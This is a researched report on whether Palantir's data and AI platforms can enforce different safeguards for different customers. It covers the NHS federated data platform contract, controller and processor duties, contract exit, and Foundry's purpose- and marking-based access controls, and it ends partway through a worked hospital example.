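# Whether one data or AI platform can enforce different safeguards for different customers

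## What is sold, to whom, and who controls it

A data platform is software that joins an organisation's separate datasets and lets its staff search, analyse and act on them. Hospitals, banks, police forces and armies buy such software, sometimes from the same company. The best-known seller is Palantir Technologies, an American firm that began in 2003 by writing software for US intelligence agencies. Palantir now supplies the "federated data platform" of the National Health Service (NHS) in England, under a £330 million contract from 2023. It also supplies US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports people. According to a Palantir spokesperson in Digital Health News' *Concerns mount over NHS software supplier’s links with ICE* (2026), ICE has used the software since 2011, British police also use it, and Ukraine uses it in its defence against Russia.

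NHS England, which runs the health service, has replied to critics that the supplier "must only operate under the instruction of the NHS when processing data". That promise covers one use of a product that other customers use for very different purposes. Can a use-specific safeguard like this hold inside software built for all of them? Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI face the same question because they sell AI models to both businesses and defence ministries. The answer depends first on what the customers share and whose servers the software runs on.

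### The products and the customers

Palantir sells four platforms. It calls one of them, Foundry, its "foundational data operations platform" in its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). Engineers connect a customer's data sources to Foundry, analysts clean the data, and the software maps the result onto things that staff recognise. Palantir calls this map the Ontology, and describes it in a white paper on privacy (Palantir, 2024) as the nouns and verbs of an organisation's work. In a hospital, the nouns might be patients, beds and operating theatres, and one verb might be "book a theatre slot".

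Gotham does similar work for defence and intelligence agencies. It combines sensor data in near real time and helps analysts hand plans to units in the field. AIP, which Palantir launched in 2023, connects large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to a customer's data and operations. Other companies make the commercial models AIP offers, so a customer may have to follow both Palantir's rules and the model maker's usage policy, a list of forbidden uses that customers accept by contract. The fourth platform, Apollo, installs and updates the other three.

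Palantir's products are less separate than their names suggest. Palantir says Foundry "underpins" AIP and is "often deployed as the base layer" for Gotham. All of the company's commercial customers and many of its government customers use Foundry. In many cases, then, the military product is the commercial product with more tools added.

At the end of 2025 Palantir had 954 customers. Their staff included car workers and pharmaceutical researchers in the United States, public health administrators in Britain and special forces personnel. Palantir counts each body that signs its own contract and receives its own invoices as a separate customer, so the US Food and Drug Administration, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health are three customers, although they belong to the same government department.

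Governments accounted for 54% of Palantir's $4.5 billion revenue in 2025, and businesses for the rest. Gerut (2026), in *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*, reported that the company's US commercial revenue ($984 million) passed its US government revenue ($953 million) for the first time in the third quarter of 2026. Because both groups of customers bring in so much revenue, Palantir has an obvious reason to keep one product for both.

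### Data, code and capability

Two customers of the same vendor might share data, code and capability (what the software enables people to do).

Palantir writes that it is "not in the business of collecting, mining, or selling data", and that customers bring data "to which they already have access". An undated US licence agreement from Palantir gives a hosted customer access to "a single instance" of the software, meaning its own running copy. If the company keeps to this, an ICE officer cannot see NHS records merely because both organisations use Palantir. These are the vendor's own statements, but the critics whom Digital Health News interviewed did not allege such a leak. Customers can still decide to share data, and Palantir lists extending a platform "beyond the customer's four walls" to partners and suppliers among its sales strategies.

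Palantir's business model depends on sharing code across customers. In a white paper on Apollo for prospective buyers, Palantir (2025) says that "engineers write code once that works for all environments". By its count, more than 250 engineering teams ship over 400 services to more than 700 environments, from public clouds to customers' own data centres. When a dangerous flaw came to light in log4j, a widely used logging component, Palantir sent the fix to over 200 environments within hours, including classified networks. Customers also share security features. According to Palantir's *Security*, an overview page in the product documentation, a small business and a federal agency get the same core controls, including audit logs and access rules. Palantir can therefore give every customer the same safeguard at little extra cost. Customers differ mostly in whether anyone switches the safeguard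 on, and how.

Capability is harder to define. The ability to join records about a person and act on the result can help a hospital find every patient overdue for a scan or an immigration agency find people to deport. In a January 2026 letter to Palantir, Zack Polanski, the leader of the Green Party in Britain, cited reports of an immigration tool that maps potential deportation targets and provides a dossier on each person, with a "confidence score" for the person's current address. Such a tool doesn't need hospital data. Palantir is open about how general this ability is, writing that its commercial customers "often faced fundamentally similar challenges" to those of the intelligence agencies.

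The company also learns from each customer. Its engineers work alongside users, and it tells investors that this work helps it bring "new use cases and new applications" to other customers. Lessons from one deployment can therefore improve another, even if no records move between them. But a vendor can also offer different capabilities to different buyers, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov, a version of its model for US national security agencies.

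The distinction between data and code separates two objections raised in Britain. David Wrigley of the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, told Digital Health News that immigration enforcement and work in conflict zones would be "completely incompatible with the values we uphold in the delivery of care". He also warned that patients may withhold information from their doctors if they fear what others might do with it. Reliable separation between customers' data would partly address this second concern. The first is about code and capability, and separating the data would not satisfy a doctor who objects to helping pay for a product that deportation officers also use.

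### A wall between customers does not limit any of them

A platform's success at keeping customers' data apart is very little evidence that it can limit what each customer does with its own data.

Suppose a hospital clerk looks up a patient's address to post an appointment letter. The next day the clerk runs the same search because an immigration officer has phoned to ask for the address. The user, record and query are identical. The wall between customers has not failed, because both searches took place on the hospital's side and nothing crossed to another customer inside the software.

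To treat the two searches differently, the software needs information about the reason for each. Palantir's platforms can record this information as labels on data (markings) and declared purposes for access. But someone has to supply it, and the clerk may give a false reason. The hospital itself may also have decided to help the immigration officer, in which case its administrators can add that purpose to the approved list. Palantir describes these features as "available off-the-shelf for customers to deploy". The customer's administrators choose which data need protection and which purposes justify access, so customers generally configure the limits that would restrain them.

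This design is reasonable for most of what can go wrong. A hospital wants to stop a curious employee from reading a neighbour's file, and it knows far better than a software company who needs which records. But the design gives no protection if the organisation itself decides to allow access it used to forbid.

### Who runs the deployment

To enforce its own limits, a vendor needs some control over the deployment, and how much it has depends on where the software runs. For accounting purposes, Palantir divides its subscriptions into "Palantir Cloud", which runs in an environment Palantir controls, and "On-Premises Software", which runs on the customer's hardware or in the customer's own cloud account. For enforcement, deployments with no connection to outside networks belong in a separate category.

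| | Run by the vendor | In the customer's cloud account | Cut off from outside networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change settings | The customer sets access rules; Palantir controls the servers | The customer controls both | The customer sets access rules; software configuration comes from outside unless the sender hands it over |
| Who can see use | The customer, in its logs; Palantir, through security monitoring | The customer; Palantir can see the software's health if Apollo is connected | People inside the network |
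| Who ships updates | Palantir | Palantir if Apollo is connected; otherwise the customer installs them | Palantir prepares a package and someone inside imports it |
| Who can stop the service | Either side | The customer; Palantir can withhold updates and go to law | The customer; Palantir can stop sending packages and go to law |

Palantir has the most control in the first column, where it monitors users, hosts, networks and applications on its managed service and can shut off access to servers it controls. The undated US licence makes hosted access conditional on the customer's "continued and full compliance" with the agreement. Palantir also reserves the right to suspend its connectors, which are add-ons for Foundry, at any time, but those terms do not cover the platform itself. Even on the managed service, Palantir could see misuse without recognising it, because security monitoring is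 designed to catch intruders and an improper search by an authorised officer looks like ordinary work.

When Foundry runs in the customer's own cloud account, the customer does most of the security work. Palantir's *Protecting your self-hosted Foundry installation* lists many things the customer should do, including managing identities, collecting audit and security logs, restricting administrators, and patching critical flaws within 30 days. If the installation is linked to Apollo, security updates arrive automatically, and Palantir's operations team can see which version of the software is running and whether it is healthy. The team cannot tell from this information why someone opened a file, although Apollo can also display logs of individual requests if a deployment sends them.

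The customer keeps some control over updates even with the link in place. According to Palantir's *Introduction* to Apollo, the operators of each environment choose a release channel (early versions or well-tested ones) and decide when changes may happen. Palantir can force deployments off a particular version through a recall, but it describes recalls as a way to deal with faulty releases, not as a way to cut off a customer.

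Withholding updates is a slower form of pressure, because the customer's software would still work when the dispute began. Palantir tells investors that updates and support are "necessary for the software to maintain its intended utility", so a customer without them would end up with ageing, less secure software.

A network with no outside connection is the hardest case for a vendor. Palantir's *Export and Import* describes how Apollo packs new releases into a compressed "bundle" at a source hub, someone carries the bundle across by whatever transfer process the network permits, and a second hub inside the network unpacks and installs it. Palantir's *Exporting Environments* explains that people at the source hub cannot see the closed environment's health or the changes under way in it. It also explains that Apollo opens a change request when a bundle alters the environment's configuration,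 and that some changes, such as those to network security rules, need a person's approval.

Inside the closed network, configuration is read-only by default, and edits have to come from the source hub in the next bundle. A vendor that ran the source hub could in principle lock a restriction into the configuration it sends, but it could not monitor whether the restriction worked. The source hub can also grant editing rights to the closed network where settings are too sensitive for outsiders to see, and a defence ministry would presumably ask for this.

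The table leaves out people. Palantir writes that its engineers "often manage the deployment and operation" of the platforms for existing customers. An engineer working in the customer's building may know more about how staff use the software than remote monitoring could show. But the engineer's job is to make the customer successful, including by finding more uses for the product.

### Controllers, processors and purposes

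The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart divide responsibility between a controller, which decides why and how personal data are used, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. In the English health service, the NHS is the controller and Palantir is the processor. NHS England's statement that its supplier may act only on instruction describes this relationship.

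The division between controller and processor protects patients mainly against the processor, which would break the law as well as its contract if it mined hospital records for its own ends. If the controller decides on a new use, the processor's ordinary duty is to carry out the instruction. The assurance that "Palantir may only do what the NHS tells it" therefore answers people who distrust Palantir, but not those who distrust what a future government might tell the NHS to do.

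Under the rule of purpose limitation, a controller that collects data for one stated purpose may not use them for an incompatible one. A patient who gives a hospital an address for appointment letters has not given it to help the police find a relative. Palantir's white paper splits the idea into "purpose specification" (stating which data a given purpose requires) and "use limitation" (confining use to purposes that someone has authorised in advance). How much the rule restricts depends on how broadly the controller words the purpose. One of Palantir's own examples is "resource allocation within a given geography", which an official could use to justify many different uses of the data.

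Repurposing means putting data or a tool to a use other than the one for which somebody collected, bought or approved it. An agency that buys software to investigate smugglers and later uses it to trace people with expired visas has repurposed a tool, even if every search is lawful. Many new uses are harmless, and some are the reason customers buy a general platform. New uses also drive the vendor's growth. Palantir's government revenue rose by $832.7 million in 2025, and $774.0 million of the rise came from existing government customers. The company says such increases generally reflect wider adoption within the customer's organisation. Not all of that is repurposing, but a vendor whose growth comes mostly from existing customers has little incentive to hold them to the uses they first described.

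### Four questions for any safeguard

Contract terms, access rules, audit logs and customer suspensions are very different tools, but the same four questions apply to each: who sets the rule, who can change it, who can see a breach, and who can stop the use.

A hospital that runs a platform in its own cloud account might set a rule that only the appointments team may search patients' addresses. The hospital's administrators can change that rule in an afternoon. The hospital also keeps the logs that would show a breach, and it can close the offender's account. The rule is a strong safeguard against a prying clerk, but it is no safeguard against a decision by the hospital's management, because the hospital controls every part of it.

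If Palantir hosts the platform, the fourth answer changes, because the company could shut the service down. The third answer barely changes, because Palantir would have to recognise the breach among thousands of ordinary searches before it had any reason to act. Closing a hospital's platform over one improper use would also halt appointments, discharges and theatre lists.

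## What contract terms can restrict

The contract is the obvious place for a safeguard meant to bind the customer and not just the customer's staff. A hospital can change its own access rules in an afternoon, but changing a contract requires the other party's agreement, and a court can hold either side to the text.

NHS England's contract with Palantir is a good test because most of it is now public. According to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes heavily redacted Palantir FDP contract* (2024), NHS England released a first version in December 2023 that ran to 586 pages and hid most of the clause on "protection of personal data". NHS England had blanked out 417 of those pages completely, according to Good Law Project's *A win in the fight for transparency over Palantir’s NHS data contract* (2024). Good Law Project, a campaign group that brings legal cases, took the first formal step towards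 suing, and a fuller version came out in March 2024.

In its award notice, NHS England (2024) valued the contract at £182.2 million and called the commonly quoted £330 million a forecast. It pays for the platform as NHS bodies use it and has not committed to spending either amount.

### Limits on Palantir

Clause 16.2 of NHS England's *FDP Services Agreement* (2023) allows Palantir to use patients' data only to perform the contract. The company may not analyse the data for its own purposes, or base a product on any "learning or insight" it derives from them. According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, this means Palantir cannot market NHS data, even if anonymised, or train an AI model on them.

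Palantir may still collect statistics about how staff use the software. Clause 21.7 also lets each side reuse "techniques, ideas or know-how" it picks up, so an engineer who learns at one hospital how to schedule operating theatres can use that knowledge with another customer. That clause relaxes only the confidentiality rules, and clause 16.2 still forbids lessons drawn from the data themselves. This distinction seems hard to enforce when the knowledge is in an engineer's memory.

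Clause 23 sets out Palantir's duties as a processor and implements Article 28 of the GDPR, which requires a contract binding a processor to act only on the controller's documented instructions. Palantir must warn the controller immediately if it thinks an instruction breaks data protection law. If an outside body demands personal data and claims a legal right to them, Palantir must tell the controller within 24 hours. It must also keep records that prove its compliance and let the controller's auditors inspect its work.

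These duties also apply to subcontractors. Palantir needs written consent before another company may process personal data, must hold that company to the same terms, and remains liable for what it does. NHS England can also enforce the subcontracts directly. The schedules to NHS England's *FDP Services Agreement* list four subcontractors: PwC, Accenture, the consultancy Carnall Farrar, and a support unit hosted by NHS England. Palantir sells directly to the NHS. A vendor that sells through a reseller must rely on the reseller to include the vendor's rules in its own contract with the buyer, or get the buyer to accept them separately.

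NHS England, the customer, can lift several of these prohibitions. Palantir may use the data for another purpose with NHS England's "prior written consent". It may not identify the person behind a pseudonymised record (one in which a code replaces the name) unless NHS England asks it to as part of the service. A health service will sometimes need such exceptions, for instance to trace a patient whose test result was wrong.

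The contract offers little to doctors who object to Palantir's other customers. Palantir must not bring NHS England into disrepute through anything it does "in relation to this Agreement", a restriction that doesn't cover its work for ICE. NHS England has wider power over subcontractors and can have one removed for disreputable conduct unrelated to the NHS.

### Limits on the NHS

The terms that restrict the customer are much looser. NHS bodies may use the software Palantir writes specially for them for any purpose relating to their "business or function". Palantir's (2026) standard terms for British public buyers limit use to the customer's "internal business purposes". Wording like this stops a hospital from reselling the software. It hardly limits what a public body does with it internally, because legislation defines that body's functions.

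NHS England's instructions for each product on the platform give more specific purposes. Its *Part 2* (2025) covers the National Data Integration Tenant, which collects data from local NHS organisations, standardises them and passes them on. NHS England is the controller, Amazon and Microsoft provide cloud services, and nobody may access the data from outside the UK. The document is less exact about purposes, stating that data will flow onward "according to the purposes (e.g. analysis, etc.)" that the controller of each flow decides.

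The form has a space for the official who issues it on the controller's behalf, but no space for Palantir to agree to it. If the platform already has the data and tools for a new purpose, the controller may therefore need only to issue a new form.

Such instructions also shape the software's access rules. For a tool that forecasts emergency department demand, NHS England (2025) told Palantir to let a few internal users see pseudonymised data while they built the dashboard, and to show outside users only totals and operational figures. NHS England could presumably loosen these rules with new instructions.

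According to NHS England's *Frequently asked questions (FAQs)*, NHS England controls the national copy of the platform, while each hospital trust and each integrated care board (a body that plans and buys care for a region) controls its own. A government that wanted every hospital's records would therefore have to deal with many separate controllers, unless it changed the law.

NHS England also assures patients that their names and addresses stay in their own trust's copy and that the national copy contains only aggregate statistics. The instructions for the integration tenant seem to conflict with this, because they list names, addresses, phone numbers and NHS numbers among the personal data in a national product. The assurance may describe what analysts see after a privacy tool has removed the identifiers. Even then, the addresses would arrive before the tool removed them, which matters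 to anyone worried about an order from central government.

A vendor's usage policy could in theory fill the gap. The closest equivalent in the NHS contract is the "platform terms" that govern the use of Foundry. Palantir can change these without NHS England's consent on three months' written notice. NHS England then has six weeks to object, and can end the contract at no cost if the two sides don't resolve the objection within a further three weeks.

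Two conditions make changing the standard terms nearly useless for adding a use-specific safeguard. First, a change must apply to every customer of the same cloud product, so if Palantir banned immigration enforcement for the NHS this way, the ban would also bind any immigration agency using that product. Second, a change must not shift the balance of risk against NHS England or give it materially different responsibilities, which a serious restriction might well do.

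Even a good usage policy would lack force here, because Palantir cannot switch the service off. Clause 5.12 requires it to keep working during any unresolved dispute. It may end the contract only if bills go unpaid, events outside anyone's control cause long disruption, or a body that replaces NHS England becomes insolvent. These clauses override anything in the schedules that conflicts with them. Under the US licence described earlier, by contrast, hosted access depends on the customer's full compliance, and Microsoft has cut off services to a military customer for breaking its terms. NHS England had good reason to deny a supplier the power to cut off service, since hospitals need the software to stay on, but this also means Palantir could not use that power against misuse by the NHS.

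| Term in the NHS contract | Whom it restricts | Who can enforce it | Who can waive or change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes for which Palantir may use data | Palantir | NHS England | NHS England, in writing |
| Purposes for which the NHS may use the software | NHS bodies | Palantir, through the dispute procedure | The two parties; Parliament, by changing the NHS's functions |
| Usage policy (platform terms) | NHS bodies | Palantir, but it cannot suspend the service | Palantir, within the limits above |
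| Duty to follow the controller's instructions | Palantir | The controller and the data protection regulator | The controller can issue new instructions; only legislation can remove the duty |
| Terms passed down to subcontractors | Subcontractors | Palantir and NHS England | NHS England, by written consent |
| Audit rights | Palantir and subcontractors | NHS England and other controllers | NHS England, by choosing not to audit |
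| Change of law | Palantir, which must keep supplying the service | NHS England | Parliament makes the law; the parties agree who pays |
| Termination and extension | Both parties | NHS England at any time, for a payment; Palantir in the few cases above | Whichever party has the right can leave it unused |

### Two parties can undo what they agreed

Suppose NHS England and Palantir had agreed that nobody could use the platform for immigration enforcement. Neither could then drop the rule alone. If Palantir helped a hospital break it, NHS England could sue. But the two parties could delete the rule by signing an amendment. Patients could not use the contract to stop them, because patients are not parties to it.

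Clause 43 of NHS England's agreement with Palantir gives outsiders no right to enforce the agreement. Hospitals and other NHS bodies that benefit from the contract can enforce it only with NHS England's written consent, and NHS England and Palantir can amend or remove those benefits without asking them.

English law would have allowed a stronger safeguard. Under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, two parties can give an outsider an enforceable right. Once the outsider has accepted or relied on it, the parties generally cannot remove it without the outsider's consent, unless the contract reserves that power, as clause 43 does. NHS England could instead have given a patients' organisation the right to enforce a list of forbidden uses and to veto changes to the list. A safeguard meant to last even if both parties change their minds needs a right of this kind, though lawyers for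 both sides would probably have resisted giving an outsider a veto over a seven-year technology project.

NHS England can make some changes without Palantir's agreement. With 30 working days' notice, it can replace the whole clause on personal data with standard terms of the relevant type, or amend the contract to match guidance from the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator. It can also transfer the contract to another NHS body or to a successor, and Palantir must sign the transfer. The right to transfer matters because the government announced in 2025 that it would abolish NHS England and move its work into the Department of Health and Social Care. That department, which a minister runs, would then be the controller of the national copy.

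Procurement law makes a quiet amendment harder because it requires a new competition if the parties substantially change a public contract, and a rival supplier could challenge the change in court. But that rule protects competitors, and a change of purpose that doesn't affect price or scope might not trigger it. The contract also makes a quiet amendment harder by classing its own text, including later changes, as public information. However, NHS England makes the final decision on what to redact, and in 2023 it redacted most of the data protection clause.

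### The objection about a future government

Medact, a health charity, raised this weakness in a briefing sent to hospital trusts and care boards across England in March 2026. According to Health Tech World's *NHS Palantir deal could enable Reform immigration crackdown, health bosses warned* (2026), the charity argued that a "current or future government" could use the platform for abuses that existing NHS systems would not allow. Medact had in mind the stated plan of Reform UK, a party that promises mass deportation, to pass new legislation and "automatically share data" between the NHS, the Home Office (the interior ministry), the tax authority, banks and the police.

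Palantir replied that it had "no intention of and no means of" using the data in this way, and that doing so would be illegal and a breach of contract. That may reassure people who distrust Palantir, but Medact was worried about the government. If Parliament made the sharing lawful and the controller ordered it, Palantir could carry it out without breaking the law or the contract.

NHS England replies that no product on the platform records immigration or residency status, and that any request to add such data would be assessed to determine whether the use was lawful. That is true, but an immigration agency has its own records of who may stay in the country. It often lacks current addresses, which hospitals have. The Home Office was obtaining patients' addresses from the health service years before this platform existed.

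The law is a better defence than the contract because NHS England and Palantir cannot agree to waive it. Under data protection law, the Information Commissioner can fine an organisation up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Doctors and hospitals also owe patients a duty of confidence under the common law, and the Human Rights Act protects private life. A government that wanted to remove these protections would have to win votes in Parliament and defend itself in public and probably in court, which is far harder than amending a contract.

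A government with a large majority could still change the law, and the contract would then adapt to it. Under clause 13, a general change in the law does not release Palantir from its obligations. If the change is specific to this kind of service and nobody could have foreseen it, Palantir can ask for more money or for relief from particular duties, but it gets no right to end the contract. Some military buyers want AI companies to accept an explicit "any lawful use" clause, and the terms of the NHS contract come close to having the same effect.

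Yan and Sethi (2026), in *Why Palantir’s UK Health Data System Matters Beyond Surveillance Fears*, reported that Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir in Britain, has said the company would follow a Reform government's directives to use NHS data in immigration enforcement. Palantir did not respond to their request for comment. That position would be consistent with the contract, which Palantir would probably breach by refusing a lawful instruction.

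The remaining dispute is over how much the platform adds to the state's existing powers. Police can already ask the NHS for information when they investigate a murder or look for a missing person. But by one count that Yan and Sethi cite, the health service's data sit in 44,000 IT systems across 26,000 organisations. This fragmentation has been an accidental safeguard, because a mass search would take enormous effort. The platform is meant to reduce that effort. One NHS document describes a "Person Ontology" that gives each patient a unique code and links records from different care settings to it. The code replaces the name, but the Information Commissioner warns that pseudonymised data are not anonymous.

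Tom Bartlett, an NHS technologist who helped build the platform and supports it, told Yan and Sethi that he does worry about a Reform government, but asked whether the answer was to leave the records too disordered to use for any purpose, good or bad. His question is fair, since patients also suffer when a hospital can't find their records. But in asking it, he concedes Medact's main point, that connecting the records makes both good and bad uses easier. The contract does little to prevent the bad uses once the customer wants them.

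### Leaving the contract

On paper, the customer's strongest right is to leave. NHS England can end its contract with Palantir at any time if it makes a termination payment. It also had the cheaper option of letting the contract expire after its first three years, in early 2027. Politicians and newspapers called this a "break clause", but the contract ends automatically at that point unless NHS England chooses to extend it.

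In June 2026 a committee of MPs urged the government to end Palantir's NHS contract and called the company's role an "unacceptable point of weakness", according to BNN Bloomberg's *UK reviewing Palantir’s NHS contract amid pressure to use break clause* (2026). The government reviewed the contract, and by early November ministers had concluded that removing Palantir would be "too disruptive", according to a Financial Times report cited in Marsden's *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract* (2026).

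On 16 November the health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir's NHS data platform contract would run for two more years, to March 2029. Stan (2026) reported in *UK to end Palantir’s NHS data platform contract in 2029, not now* that the formal search for a new contract will begin in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination". He did not say whether Palantir may bid again.

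The timing suggests that ministers had left themselves little room. NHS England must give at least 90 days' notice of an extension. The award notice gives the end date as 15 February 2027, so the last day to give notice was 17 November, the day after Frith spoke. NHS England's explainer says the term ends in March, which would have allowed a few more weeks. No replacement could have been ready by either date.

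Campaigners disagreed about what they had won. In *WIN*, Good Law Project (2026) celebrated an "incredible government climbdown". Hegarty (2026) of the campaign group Foxglove thought the outcome looked like the lock-in his group had warned about for years. In *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, he wrote that Palantir's chief lobbyist had emailed MPs that morning to explain how the company would use the extra time to improve its position for future contracts.

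Hegarty has the stronger argument so far, because the 2029 date is a minister's promise, not a term of the contract. NHS England can still add two one-year extensions, which would take the deal to March 2031. An 18-month tender starting in July 2027 would finish around January 2029, leaving about two months to move every hospital, and one starting in December 2027 would finish after the contract's end date. Under national planning guidance, every trust and care board should join the platform and start using its main products by 2028/29, the year the contract is due to end.

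NHS England tried to avoid this dependence. It negotiated short terms, the right to export its data at any time and a plan for moving to another supplier. It owns the data model it commissioned and has trained its own engineers. But Palantir owns Foundry, so tools that staff have built on it would need rebuilding or at least converting. Not every hospital depends on the system. Good Law Project cited freedom of information replies showing that 29 trusts listed as beneficiaries had never used it. Removing it was still too disruptive, and will get harder if the planning guidance succeeds.

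A customer that becomes dependent enough on a product can lawfully stop looking for alternatives. The Ministry of Defence planned a three-year contract with Palantir from April 2026 without a competition, partly on the ground that a change of supplier would cause "disproportionate technical difficulties", which is a valid reason under procurement law.

An organisation can refuse the platform most easily before joining it. Greater Manchester's care board, which serves 2.8 million people, has held off, citing value for money, public trust and its own technology, which it considers better. Patients do not have that choice. Good Law Project reported that more than 60,000 people had opted out of medical research by September 2026 over privacy concerns. NHS England describes the platform as a tool for care and planning, not external research, so these opt-outs probably hurt researchers more than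 they limit the platform.

Exit also solves only some of the problems people raise. It would satisfy doctors who don't want to work with Palantir and MPs who don't want to rely on an American supplier, but it would not address Medact's worry about the government, because the linked records would pass to the next supplier. "You could pull Palantir out," Bartlett told Yan and Sethi, "but the danger remains." Frith wants the replacement to use open standards and work across different systems. That should make the next supplier easier to replace, but it could also make hospital records easier to connect to another department's database.

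## Access controls that depend on purpose

Unlike a contract, an access control can stop a search before anyone sees the result. But the software has to take the reason for the search into account if it is to block a hospital clerk from looking up an address for an immigration officer on the phone, while still allowing the same search for an appointment letter.

Commercial platforms mostly grant or deny requests based on who the user is. Researchers have also designed databases in which every query includes a purpose and an exact test determines whether that purpose is acceptable.

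### How Foundry decides a request

Suppose the clerk tries to open a dataset of patients' addresses in Foundry. Palantir's *Security and governance* divides the decision into authentication (who the user is) and authorisation (what that user may see). The clerk has to get through five checks:

1. Identity: the clerk signs in. On its managed service, Palantir requires a second proof of identity as well as a password.
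2. Organisation: the dataset sits in a project, which is a container for related files. The clerk must be a member or guest of at least one organisation that the project admits.
3. Role: the clerk needs a role on the project, such as Viewer or Editor. Anyone with the Owner role can make someone else an Owner.
4. Markings: the clerk must be a member of every marking on the dataset. An Owner who lacks one of them cannot open the file at all.
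5. Row and column filters: the platform compares the clerk's attributes with a policy and returns only the matching rows and fields, for example patients of the clerk's own clinic.

Government customers can add classifications such as Secret and Top Secret. Palantir's *Classification-based Access Controls* describes two differences between these and ordinary markings. Classifications form a hierarchy, so clearance for Top Secret also covers Secret. They can also offer alternatives, so a file released to Britain and Canada opens for users from either country, whereas a file with two ordinary markings opens only for someone who holds both.

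That makes ordinary markings an awkward way to represent purposes. If the hospital put separate scheduling and billing markings on its address dataset, only staff with both could open it. To let either team use the addresses, it would have to give both teams a single "patient address" marking, and the software would then no longer distinguish between the two purposes.

Apart from prompts that ask users to type a reason, Foundry's closest equivalent to a declared purpose is the scoped session. According to Palantir's *Markings*, a customer can make users choose a subset of their markings when they log in, and a banner then shows which kind of work they are doing. A hospital could set up separate sessions for scheduling and billing. But a clerk with access to both can switch between them in a menu, and some users may be able to work with all their markings at once.

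### Which limits follow the data

A user who is allowed to read data can usually copy, combine or summarise them, so it matters whether a rule still applies to the result. Palantir's *Access control propagation* sorts the platform's rules into mandatory controls, which follow data into new datasets, and discretionary controls, which do not.

| Control | Type | What the user needs | Does it follow the data? |
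|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Mandatory | Membership of one organisation on the project | Yes |
| Marking | Mandatory | Membership of every marking on the data | Yes |
| Classification | Mandatory | Clearance that satisfies the classification | Yes |
| Role | Discretionary | A role on the project or file | No |
| Row or column filter | Discretionary | Attributes that match the policy | No |

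Suppose the hospital filters its addresses so that staff see only their own clinic's patients. A cardiology analyst, who can see 400 rows, runs a pipeline that copies them into a new table. The new table has no filter, so anyone whose role gives them access to it can read all 400 addresses. If the original dataset had carried a "patient address" marking, the new table would have inherited it, and staff without access to that marking could not have opened the table.

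The filter worked correctly in this example, because the analyst saw only the permitted rows. In Palantir's terms, the access guarantee held, but there was no propagation guarantee. The same happens when a function returns a result, an outside application reads data through Palantir's programming tools, someone downloads a file, or a language model looks something up through AIP Logic, a tool for building AI workflows. Once the rows are in the model's context (the text it works from), it can summarise them or pass them on without any link to the original filter.

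Palantir therefore recommends a marking when protection has to extend to derived data, and both a marking and a filter when different staff should also see different rows. It suggests markings for exports too, but they are much less effective there. A marking limits who can open the data, and so who can export them, but it cannot stop someone from emailing a spreadsheet already on a laptop, because Foundry no longer controls the file.

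### Who may remove a marking

Palantir lets some people remove markings so that they don't follow data forever. For example, if an analyst strips out names and birth dates and produces a count of patients by district, the count shouldn't need the same protection as the original records.

Palantir's *Manage markings* lists separate permissions to manage a marking and its list of members, to apply the marking, and to remove it. A fourth permission, membership, lets a person see the data behind the marking. An administrator can therefore manage a marking without being able to read the data, although someone who controls the list of members could presumably add themselves. Whoever creates a marking automatically gets permission to manage it, and Palantir recommends giving the permissions to different people so that no single administrator controls everything.

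The quickest way to remove a marking is to take it off the file or folder where someone first applied it. This requires permission to apply and remove that marking, plus a suitable role on the file. The marking then disappears immediately from every dataset that inherited it.

Stopping a marking partway down a pipeline takes more work. Palantir's *Remove inherited Markings and Organizations* explains that a developer adds an instruction called "stop_propagating" to the code that builds the new dataset. The instruction takes effect only on a protected branch, a version of the code that nobody can change without approval. Someone with permission to remove the marking must approve the change, but they do not have to be a member of the marking and may never have seen the data.

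By default, any later change to the code in that repository needs a new approval, even a change to a different file. This is sensible because a developer could otherwise get approval for a harmless table and add the addresses a week later. But an administrator can switch off this requirement. Restoring protection is easier than removing it. Palantir's *Remove markings and organizations from outputs* says users can undo a removal without special permissions.

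The approval rule for restrictions based on organisation is weaker. When a project is open to two organisations, removing one inherited restriction removes both, and the developer needs approval only from the organisation named in the code. If a hospital and a local council shared a project and the code named only the council, the council's administrator could approve a wider release of the data without the hospital's agreement. A developer can name both organisations and ask both for approval, but the software does not require this.

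Other vendors make similar choices. For example, Cloudera's *Propagating classifications through lineage* shows users how to turn propagation off at a chosen point, for all labels or only particular ones. With both vendors, the people who can remove these protections generally work for the customer.

### A formal test for purpose

A database that enforces purposes directly requires the user to state a purpose with each query. *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2004) proposes adding the purpose to the query, as in "SELECT name FROM customer FOR marketing". The database compares this purpose with a label on the data.

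The purposes form a tree, with general ones at the top and specific ones below. Each label has a set of allowed purposes and a set of prohibited purposes, and the database expands both sets before it compares anything:

- A* contains every allowed purpose and everything below it in the tree.
- P* contains every prohibited purpose, everything below it and everything above it.

A declared purpose *d* passes if and only if it is in A* and not in P*, so a purpose in both sets is prohibited.

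A prohibition extends upwards to more general purposes, which forces staff to name a more specific one. Suppose a company bans the use of a child's record for marketing by email. If an employee could get the record by declaring "marketing" in general, nothing would stop the employee from sending the email.

The set of prohibited purposes is not strictly necessary, because the database already denies access for any purpose that nobody has allowed. Byun and colleagues included it partly to shorten labels and partly to guard against mistakes. If someone later allows a very broad purpose, an explicit ban still blocks the specific uses the organisation meant to rule out.

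Purpose labels can apply to a table, column, row or cell. If a table or column fails the purpose check, the database rejects the entire query. If a row or cell fails, the database leaves out the affected records and returns the rest, which lets a company respect individual customers' choices.

Commercial products offer something similar. Adobe's *Data governance end-to-end guide* describes how a company labels fields of customer data, writes policies on which labelled fields may be used for which marketing actions, and assigns those actions to the places where it sends data. A "marketing action" is a declared purpose, and the company using the product chooses the labels, policies and actions.

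### Three purposes in a hospital

Take a small hospital table and a tree with "general" at the top. Below it are "administration" and "immigration enforcement", and below "administration" are "scheduling" and "billing". The hospital labels each column:

| | Name | Address | Next appointment | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record 1 | Rosa Lim | 8 Mill Lane | 3 March | $120 |
| Record 2 | Omar Haddad | 21 Park Road | None | $0 |
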